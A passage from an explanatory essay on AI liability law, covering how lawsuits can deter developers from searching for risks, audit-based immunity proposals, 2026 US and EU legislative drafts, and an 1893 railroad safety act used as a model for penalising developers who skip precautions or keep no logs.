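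Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because anything they find may help a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI, since the public depends on developers to discover the risks. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks developers also need legal duties to investigate risks, with independent parties checking that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that respond to the problem by protecting companies from lawsuits if they accept audits and disclose their practices. If the audits are weak, however, companies could gain immunity without careful scrutiny.

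Legislators are still deciding on liability and safety rules for AI. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers in November and plan bills on testing and liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025. Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want them back, while a leading center-right member says the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability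 rules*). A separate EU directive taking effect this month will make it easier to claim compensation for defective software.

The 1893 Act used liability to enforce a safety rule, not to replace it, by taking away a legal defense from railroads that ran unlawful cars. Ramakrishnan similarly suggests extra damages if an AI developer causes harm after failing to hire independent investigators or omitting a precaution that a comparable company was using. Legislators could apply the same idea to record-keeping by making a developer whose required logs were missing prove that it had been careful. Developers would then have a reason to keep the logs even if no inspector ever came.
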